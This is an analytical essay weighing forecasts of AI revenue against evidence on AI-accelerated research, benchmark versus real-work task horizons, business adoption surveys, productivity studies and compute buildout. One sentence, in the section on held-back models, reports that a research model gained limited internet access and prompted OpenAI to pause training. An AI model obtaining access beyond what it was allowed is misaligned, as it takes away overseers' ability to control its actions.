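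METR's other finding had more effect on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

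Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so producing two to three times as much takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

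In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI only doubled the speed of software engineers at the labs. He assumed that the gain over normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from Cotra's tenfold speed-up in November, the same calculation gives about five months, or April 2027. Coding and research aren't quite the same work, but the comparison shows how strongly the dates depend on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

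Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted material can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. The same assessment was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, and Patel relies on it too, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent forecasts would be. Using such dates to predict sales is also partly circular, because one of the three methods behind the AI Futures Project's August forecast extrapolates AI revenue.

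### From benchmarks to paid work

METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, at a 50 percent success rate. Many employers need a higher success rate, and horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 and a half hours at 50 percent success and one hour at 80 percent.

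How much reliability matters depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, an AI attempts it almost for free and succeeds with probability *q*, and someone needs *c* hours to check the result. If the person redoes every failure, the task takes *c* + (1 − *q*)*T* hours of human time on average, so using AI saves time only when *c* is less than *qT*. If the task takes four hours and the AI succeeds half the time, using it saves an hour and a half when checking takes half an hour, and nothing when checking takes two hours. Programmers can often run automated tests in minutes, which helps explain why coding agents sold so well despite their mistakes. Checking a legal opinion or a market forecast can take almost as long as writing it, or be impossible until much later.

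*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on real work by its own researchers. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They did well at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These results imply that the agents' horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, is somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of what METR measured on its tasks. Real work may lag METR's tasks by only a year, if horizons in real work also grow tenfold a year.

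In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. He compared those estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

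Naam's gap between tests and work is partly due to the benchmark estimates he uses. One of them is that the best models in September could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 percent success. This is much more generous than METR's own result in November, which was about the same length at only 50 percent. Some requests at OpenAI may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam considers, and four months is a short time in which to judge a trend. The slow growth is still the most serious evidence against the short timelines, because a widening gap would undermine the forecasts, not just delay them as a constant gap would.

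AI models are also weak at tasks that call for judgment. Labs train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in code and mathematics but is hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

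Amodei shares a little of this doubt. In Patel's February interview, he was almost certain that AI would do software engineering from start to finish, probably within one or two years, but less certain about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expected skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to such work, and said Anthropic was already seeing this happen. He also warned that an AI that writes 90 percent of the lines of code is far from doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks, which include testing, design and setting up systems.

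Patel suspects that coding is unusual because a codebase records most of what a newcomer to the project needs to know, and a model can read it. Few other jobs have such a record. If he is right, the surge in sales of coding agents is a poor guide to how soon AI will sell as well to accountants or video editors. Amodei would make up for the missing records by letting models take in more material at once. He thinks that a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, already amount to days or weeks of human reading, and that longer inputs are an engineering problem. Patel is doubtful because users report that models get worse as their inputs get very long.

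### Models that labs hold back

Even a model that passes every test earns nothing from customers if its developer decides it is too dangerous to release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If sales grow 2.4-fold a year and all the growth comes from new models, a two-week delay lowers revenue at a given date by about 3 percent. A one-year delay would lower it by almost 60 percent, although in practice wider use of existing models would make up some of the loss.

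Longer delays have become plausible. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. An internal model could still raise sales indirectly by helping researchers build safer or cheaper models to sell. A lab that held back alone would probably lose customers to its rivals, so an industry-wide delay would be hard to sustain without an agreement.

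Some of the people with the shortest timelines are asking for such an agreement. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast, but in the same post they urge an industry-wide pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, and wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until their security and safety methods catch up. If governments or labs took this advice, both the capabilities and the revenue would arrive later. In Amodei's slowest plausible case, holding the model back for one year would delay the trillions in revenue from 2030 to 2031.

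## How quickly businesses adopt AI and what they gain from it

Amodei's forecast allows businesses about two years to put very capable AI to work, but Patel doubts they would need that long. In their February interview, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do a job. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, partly because hiring a stranger is a risk. Once an employer has tested one copy of a model, it can add any number of identical copies, and these can share knowledge.

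Amodei replied that the same product spreads at different speeds in different companies. Startups adopt Claude Code many months before a large food company does, even though a developer can install it just as easily at either. Even after the large company approves the purchase, someone has to change security permissions and rewrite old software that gets in the way. But Amodei said some big companies want the product enough to take shortcuts around their own purchasing rules.

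Amodei and Patel disagree less than this suggests. Amodei said that today's models are not AGI and that deployment was held back partly because they could not reliably operate a computer through its screen, which is a limit on capability. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown. They mainly disagree about how long firms would wait to adopt the models once they were good enough. Patel's view is more favorable to AI companies, because if weak models are all that holds customers back, sales should jump soon after the models improve.

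Low AI sales today could result from businesses being slow to adopt the models or from the models being too weak, so cases where only one of these causes varies are more useful evidence. All firms can buy the same models, so if young firms use them far more than old firms in the same line of work, the obstacle is probably within the old firms. If a company's lawyers and security staff have already approved AI but only its programmers use it much, the models are probably weak at the other work. And if existing customers sharply increase their use soon after a better model comes out, the previous model's weaknesses had limited their use.

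### Earlier technologies

Economists who expect slow adoption often point to electric motors. The economic historian Paul David described their spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations.

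In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. That required new factories and people who knew how to design them, and an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to replace it quickly.

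Computers took less time, but still decades. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only around 1995. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) found a similar delay inside 527 large American firms. Computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity growth when measured over five to seven years as when measured over one. They attributed the difference to firms slowly reorganising around computers.

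The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner. The average covers technologies from steamships to the internet, so it is a poor forecast for AI, which was available in most of the world within months of ChatGPT's launch. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, which is more relevant, found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but have fallen further behind in how heavily they use them.

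Most of these delays were also in productivity gains or widespread use, and a technology's makers can earn a lot before either arrives. Computer companies were among the world's largest businesses long before 1995. History is therefore stronger evidence against a rapid rise in economic growth than against a rapid rise in AI sales.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt them. A lab can train a better model in months, but product developers then have to learn where it fails, and people and institutions change their habits even more slowly. Adoption is slowest in fields where mistakes are dangerous. For example, they cite a tool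 for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They also doubt claims that AI has spread at record speed, because these count anyone who has tried a chatbot. In an early survey they cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

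In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several *AI 2027* authors. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. A reader can therefore accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about today's AI and still expect fast change soon, if they accept the AI Futures Project's dates for strong AGI.

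Those who doubt that the historical cases apply to AI usually argue that its users need little new equipment. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, while offices already have computers and internet connections, and labs can improve their models without customers installing anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that close to 53 percent of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, and that it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. This addresses the need for equipment, but only part of the need to reorganise work, which delayed the gains from motors for longer than their price did. AI may shorten the reorganisation too, by writing the software that connects it to a company's systems. Amodei said that models can already do this work, but that someone still has to tell them to.

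### Having AI, using it often and paying a lot for it

The best measure of how many American businesses use AI comes from the Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces how the survey's question about AI has changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which raised the figures at once, so those from before and after the change are not comparable. Since 19 October 2026, the bureau has called the technology "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order.

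On the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3 percent of employers in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0 percent on 1 November, so the odd new wording seems to have made little difference. If use kept rising at this rate, about eight percentage points a year, half of American employers would be using AI by the end of 2029.

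This measure gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses that the bureau collected last winter from roughly a tenth of the businesses it asked. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms had 32 percent of the employees. Use was highest, at 50 to 60 percent, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

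Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they ask different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals about their own use at work. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The financial technology company Ramp instead counts its customers' card and invoice payments, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for October.

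| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US employers | Any use in the last two weeks | 25% (November 2026) |
| Allen | US individuals | Use of generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) |
| Kharazian | US businesses that use Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, answered by executives | Current use by the firm | 69% (winter 2025–26) |
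| McKinsey, via Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |

These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI. In the Census data, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

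Spending on AI varies far more than use. The median firm in Ramp's data paid $16.32 per employee in October, less than the price of one chatbot subscription. A typical firm in the top 10 percent paid $801 per employee, and one in the top 1 percent paid $10,200. The top 1 percent account for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. They are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

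Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses, but their median AI spending of $16.32 per employee a month, or $196 a year, is consistent with a broader survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026). More than half of the firms in that survey expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, and the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

American companies have roughly 135 million employees. If they all spent as much on AI per employee as Ramp's median firm, the total would be about $26 billion a year. If they spent as much as the top tenth, it would be about $1.3 trillion. AI revenue could reach trillions by 2030 without ordinary companies spending as much as today's most enthusiastic startups, but they would have to spend about fifty times as much as they do now, unless consumers, other countries or the heaviest users made up the difference.

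Ordinary companies have been moving slowly in that direction. The median was $11.38 a month in an earlier edition of the index, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and it rose by 93 cents in October. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers grew only 1.65 percent that month, and their spending on Anthropic's tokens grew 0.5 percent. But Anthropic's own run rate rose 14 percent that month, so most of its growth must have come from customers or sales channels that Ramp's data cover poorly, perhaps very large companies, foreign buyers or purchases through cloud providers. The data are therefore better for comparing types of firms than for tracking the labs' revenue.

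### Weak models or slow companies

Spending by department supports Patel's argument. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Many of these companies have already approved an AI supplier, so general legal and security reviews can't fully explain why their other departments buy so little. The gap is easier to explain if AI models are better at code than at other work. But programmers can also adopt AI more easily, since they can install tools themselves and test the results, while a finance department may need a separate review before it gives an AI access to its records.

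The timing of the sales surge supports the same conclusion. From the end of 2025 to this autumn, the share of American firms using AI grew about 1.4-fold, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate more than quadrupled. If their customer numbers outside America grew at a similar rate, the average customer must now spend about three times as much. The surge began when coding agents became good enough for serious work. Firms that already had a Claude account needed no new legal approval, and they bought much more once the product improved.

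Customer support may be following coding. Its share of the spending in Ramp's data rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, a fast rise for a department with few programmers. Four months of a new dataset is weak evidence, though, and Kharazian notes that support chatbots can run on cheaper models, so they may bring the labs less money than coding did.

The best evidence for Amodei would be young companies using the same models much more than old ones. JPMorganChase found something like this in small-business payments, where firms founded in 2025 reached a 10 percent rate of paid AI use within six months, while older firms took years. But much of that difference is automatic, because a business that opened in 2019 had to wait more than three years for ChatGPT to exist. A fair test would compare how much firms of different ages started using AI after the same date. Ramp's heaviest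 AI spenders are also mostly young companies, but they do an unusual amount of programming, so it is hard to tell whether their age or their work explains their spending.

Businesses don't seem to be meeting many unexpected obstacles in adopting AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6 percent were using it. Plans were less reliable earlier in the boom. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. Adoption may still be difficult even when businesses meet their plans, because managers who know their company is slow will plan for that.

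Most AI use still seems to need a person in charge. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reasons that agents working around the clock would spread use more evenly over the week. Sunday would have 14.3 percent of the tokens used by Ramp's businesses if use were perfectly even, but it had 9.8 percent in late 2025 and only 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Patel could say that agents aren't good enough to work unsupervised, and Amodei could say that companies haven't yet allowed them to. The measure would miss an agent that worked through Tuesday night on a task someone gave it that afternoon.

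The evidence suggests that limits on what models can do explain more of today's low spending than slow purchasing does. It is a weaker guide to how long companies would take to adopt a "country of geniuses", since nobody has been able to offer them one. The closest example is coding, where the most eager customers multiplied their spending within a year of getting a good product. That makes Amodei's estimate of one or two years believable for them. But most other companies have barely increased their spending, and his forecast depends on many of them as well.

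### What workers and companies gain

Several controlled studies have found that AI speeds up particular kinds of work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing assignments and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users finished about 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed about 5,200 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained about twice that, and the most experienced agents gained little.

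AI slowed experienced programmers down in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. When Patel raised the trial with Amodei, Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. He estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

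The trial is a good reason to distrust workers' estimates of their own speed, including at Anthropic. But it came before the coding agents that now dominate AI sales, so it is a poor guide to today's tools. When METR tried to repeat it with newer models, many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI, which made the results unreliable. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools help, although these developers had been wrong before about whether AI helped them.

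Even a large gain on some tasks can leave a company's results almost unchanged. If everyone at a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives did, and got 30 percent more done in that time, the firm's output would rise by about 1.1 percent. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives reported that AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives predicted a similar gain to the 1.1 percent estimate, 1.4 percent over the next three years. American executives predicted 2.25 percent.

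McKinsey's respondents were more positive. According to Benaich, who invests in AI companies, 37 percent attributed at least some increase in operating profit to AI. The two surveys don't contradict each other much, since McKinsey's respondents often work for large companies, and "some" increase could be very small. Executives in both surveys also have to guess how their firms would have done without AI.

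Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study of more than 21,000 American firms, reports that companies that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent. AI may have helped these firms, but thriving firms also have more money and more reason to try new software, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference AI caused.

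### "Zero financial payoff"

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, argued in the company's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had so far produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside the technology sector. Lichtenberg (2026) describes his evidence in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Slok compared the seven biggest technology firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the other 493. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven and flat at the rest. He also cited a national productivity measure that showed no gain from AI.

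Slok's averages can't show whether AI pays off for the companies that use it, because they mix heavy users with firms that barely use it. Suppose a typical firm spends $200 a year per employee on AI and gets back five times that, or $1,000. At a company with revenue of $500,000 per worker, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, far too little to notice among changes in prices, demand and interest rates. With spending this low, one would expect flat averages whether or not AI works well.

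The division is also rough, because the 493 include chipmakers and software companies. Several of the seven owe part of their growth to selling AI or the equipment for it, and that growth is weak evidence of the benefits of using AI. Even when AI saves money, margins can stay flat if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers. Companies also pay for software and training at the start, while Brynjolfsson and Hitt's work on computers suggests that most of the gains come years later.

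Apollo has also been too quick before to report a change in the direction of AI adoption. In September 2025 it published a chart, based on Census data, that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison updated the chart this autumn. The Census Bureau has changed its survey question, so the old and new figures can't be compared directly, but under the new question, use by companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October.

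Slok's finding is still evidence against the view that AI has already transformed ordinary companies. His explanation matters for AI revenue because he believes mainstream companies see no effect on profits and have begun to treat AI as a cost to control. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects the investment to pay off eventually in higher productivity and profits. Both could be right if companies spend several years controlling AI costs before the payoff comes.

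### Companies that limit what staff spend

Some companies are already holding down those bills. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff because it does most jobs well enough. The most advanced models' share of the tokens Ramp's customers used fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent. Ramp sells software for controlling AI costs, so it may hear from unusually thrifty companies.

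A default model limits AI revenue only mildly, because an employee with a hard problem can usually still choose the better model. A fixed cap on spending per person would limit it much more. If every American company allowed $200 a month for each employee and everyone used all of it, the total would be $324 billion a year. A company might well choose a cap of that size if it thinks of AI as office software, but one that thinks of AI as extra labour would compare the bill with wages and could justify spending many times more.

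The heaviest users have not yet accepted such limits. Their typical monthly spending fell by almost 10 percent in August, when many engineers were on holiday, to about $7,200 per employee, but it had reached $10,200 by October. The group is small, and Ramp often revises its figures.

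## Whether enough computing power can be built and paid for

The supply of computing power, or compute, limits how much AI companies can sell. Data centres cost money even when no one uses them, so each new one raises the revenue AI companies need. The industry measures compute by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The limit on sales depends on how much a lab earns per gigawatt. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel, gave estimates in Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said at one point that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt of inference, and at another that it was making more than $60 billion. He estimated that labs used about 40 percent of their compute for inference and the rest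 for research and training, so the lower figure implies about $20 billion a year per gigawatt of total compute. Anthropic's sales are consistent with that estimate. By Dylan Patel's account, the company started 2026 with less than 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5, so it probably had about 4 when its run rate reached $81 billion.

If each gigawatt of AI compute earns $20 billion a year, revenue of $2 trillion a year takes 100 gigawatts, and $10 trillion takes 500. Dylan Patel expects the world to have just over 200 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2028, and his figures imply about 300 a year later. That would be enough for $2 trillion before 2030 if a third of it earned as much per gigawatt as Anthropic's does. Reaching $10 trillion with it would require labs to earn far more per gigawatt.

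The labs might well earn more per gigawatt. Dylan Patel thinks they could earn $70 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt by the end of 2027 if they can keep releasing their best models. But he also expects them to move compute from customers to research. If inference fell to 25 percent of their compute and each gigawatt of inference still earned $50 billion, earning $2 trillion would take 160 gigawatts in total.

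### Amodei's gigawatts

In his February interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure roughly tripled each year. He projected 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, and concluded that the industry would be spending multiple trillions of dollars a year on compute by 2028 or 2029.

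He didn't make clear whether the 300 gigawatts were all the compute in use in 2029 or only what the industry would add that year. "Building" suggests yearly additions, in which case the industry would add about 450 gigawatts from 2026 to 2029, and running them all would cost between $4.4 trillion and $6.8 trillion a year. If 300 gigawatts was the total, the cost would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The annual cost reaches the trillions in 2029 either way, but it gets close to $2 trillion by the end of 2028 only if he meant yearly additions.

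Dylan Patel's more recent figures start higher and grow much more slowly.

| Gigawatts | Amodei | Dylan Patel: added in the year | Dylan Patel: world total at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | 30 | about 80 |
| 2027 | 30–40 | 50 | about 130 |
| 2028 | 100 | 70 | just over 200 |
| 2029 | 300 | 90–100 | about 300 |

(He gave the total only for 2028. The other totals come from adding or subtracting his yearly additions.)

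If Amodei was counting added capacity, his figure for 2029 is about three times too high by this account. But the world would still have about 300 gigawatts by the end of that year, because construction in 2026 has been at least twice what he assumed. At his price, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So his conclusion about spending holds even though compute isn't tripling.

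Other estimates are lower. Apollo expects about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, according to Pringle (2026), in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*. To bring in $2 trillion, nearly all of that capacity would have to earn as much per gigawatt as Anthropic's compute does now. Dylan Patel himself considers about 80 gigawatts the most one could hope to add in 2028.

Amodei's trillions here are also a cost: the amount the industry would spend on compute if it kept building. Customers would have to pay more than that for the labs to make a profit.

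### Chips, power and construction

The tightest limit on chip production may be the supply of machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines in 2030. Each costs around $400 million, and he thinks a buyer could resell one for more than $1 billion.

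Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such a shortage could last, and used Dylan Patel's model of chip factories to explain why. A factory that makes a gigawatt's worth of chips every year costs about $6 billion, including $3 billion to $4 billion for tools. If each gigawatt earned AI companies $100 billion a year, the factory's chips would bring in $1.5 trillion over five years. The first year's chips would be used for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. He argued that with so much money at stake, someone would pay for more mirrors.

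The arithmetic is right, but it attributes to the chip factory revenue that also depends on everyone else's spending. Fifteen gigawatt-years of compute cost $150 billion to $225 billion at Amodei's price. The assumed revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt is also well above the figure of about $50 billion to $60 billion that Dylan Patel gave for Anthropic, and labs use only part of their compute to serve customers. At $20 billion per gigawatt of total compute, the factory would support $300 billion in revenue over the five years. That is still 50 times the factory's cost, so there is a real incentive to expand.

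Dylan Patel answered that expansion is delayed because demand has to pass from the labs to the cloud companies, then to chipmakers, toolmakers and mirror makers, and each supplier waits to be convinced before it expands. When he and Dwarkesh Patel had spoken a few months earlier, the mirror maker Carl Zeiss did not think it needed to support 100 machines a year, but it had since changed its mind. Dylan Patel expects no crash programme to speed up mirror production in the next couple of years, because the money is already going elsewhere.

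Electricity is the other physical constraint. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) projected up to 100 gigawatts of new American demand by 2030 and warned that a lack of power or supplies could prevent companies from meeting it. Constant demand of 100 gigawatts would equal about a fifth of the electricity Americans use today. In Bloomberg's *Apollo Says AI Energy Gap ‘Will Not Be Closed in Our Lifetime’* (2025), the Apollo executive Dave Stangis said the world's grids would not catch up with AI's needs in our lifetime.

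His claim is about grids, and AI companies have begun to bypass them. Anthropic plans data centres powered by gas, according to EconoTimes. But a power plant takes longer to build than a data centre, so a growing industry has to pay for plants years before it can use them. Local politics could slow construction further. Dylan Patel mentions bans or moratoriums on data centres in New York and Texas, and an attempt in Ohio to make data centre owners pay their neighbours' property taxes.

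The physical limits probably rule out continued tripling, which would soon require more machines and power plants than suppliers plan to make. They are weaker evidence against $2 trillion in revenue, since the slower expansion Dylan Patel expects would still allow it.

### The danger of ordering too much

Labs order compute a year or two ahead, which is why Amodei would not buy $1 trillion a year of it for 2027. As he explained to Patel, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion in early 2026. If it grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027, enough on paper to pay for $1 trillion a year of compute from then on. But such contracts run for about five years, so Anthropic would be committing to $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

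If sales grow tenfold a year, they take only five weeks to rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion, so a five-week delay would leave them 20 percent short of $1 trillion. If sales were a full year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill.

If a lab expects its sales to grow by a factor of *g* each year and they arrive a year late, it has only 1/*g* of the revenue it planned for. To survive that without outside money, a lab expecting tenfold growth can commit at most a tenth of its planned revenue to compute, and a lab expecting threefold growth can commit at most a third. The faster a lab expects to grow, the smaller the share of its forecast revenue it can safely commit.

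Profit margins give AI labs some protection if revenue grows more slowly than expected. Amodei described a simplified lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and the other half for training. Its revenue could fall a third short of expectations and still cover the compute bill. If the lab expected revenue to grow tenfold a year, it could withstand a delay of about two months in that growth. If it expected 2.4-fold growth, it could withstand a delay of five or six months.

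Anthropic's growth in 2026 has so far been close to the tenfold path. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, within reach of $100 billion by the end of the year. But if Anthropic grew 2.4-fold in 2027, the pace at which the two leading labs have grown since August, it would end that year at about $240 billion, and a lab with $1 trillion a year of compute on order would be ruined.

Ordering too little compute is also expensive, but a lab can survive it. The lab has to turn customers away, take compute from its researchers, or buy more at short notice. According to Dylan Patel, a gigawatt of compute normally rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, but SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25 billion to $40 billion for capacity it had already built. Anthropic could pay such prices and still make money on inference. Rijo reported that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term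 compute in the third quarter and made an operating loss.

Dwarkesh Patel suspected that Amodei's caution about buying compute revealed doubts about the technology. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real "country of geniuses", because they could start their own companies if no existing company wanted to hire them. Amodei replied that the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and that a lab that had ordered compute for the earlier date would be bankrupt by then. He also expected each extra dollar spent on training to improve the models less than the one before.

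Amodei has the stronger argument. Suppose a lab is 80 percent sure that demand will arrive on time, and a large order would bankrupt it if demand came late. Placing that order might give the highest expected profit in any one year. But the lab has to order every year, and after three such gambles it would have only a 51 percent chance of still existing. A cautious order is therefore strong evidence that a lab is uncertain about timing, but very little evidence of how much it expects AI to earn eventually.

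Anthropic nevertheless had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes's report on the company's filing. Some of the contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. About $70.7 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

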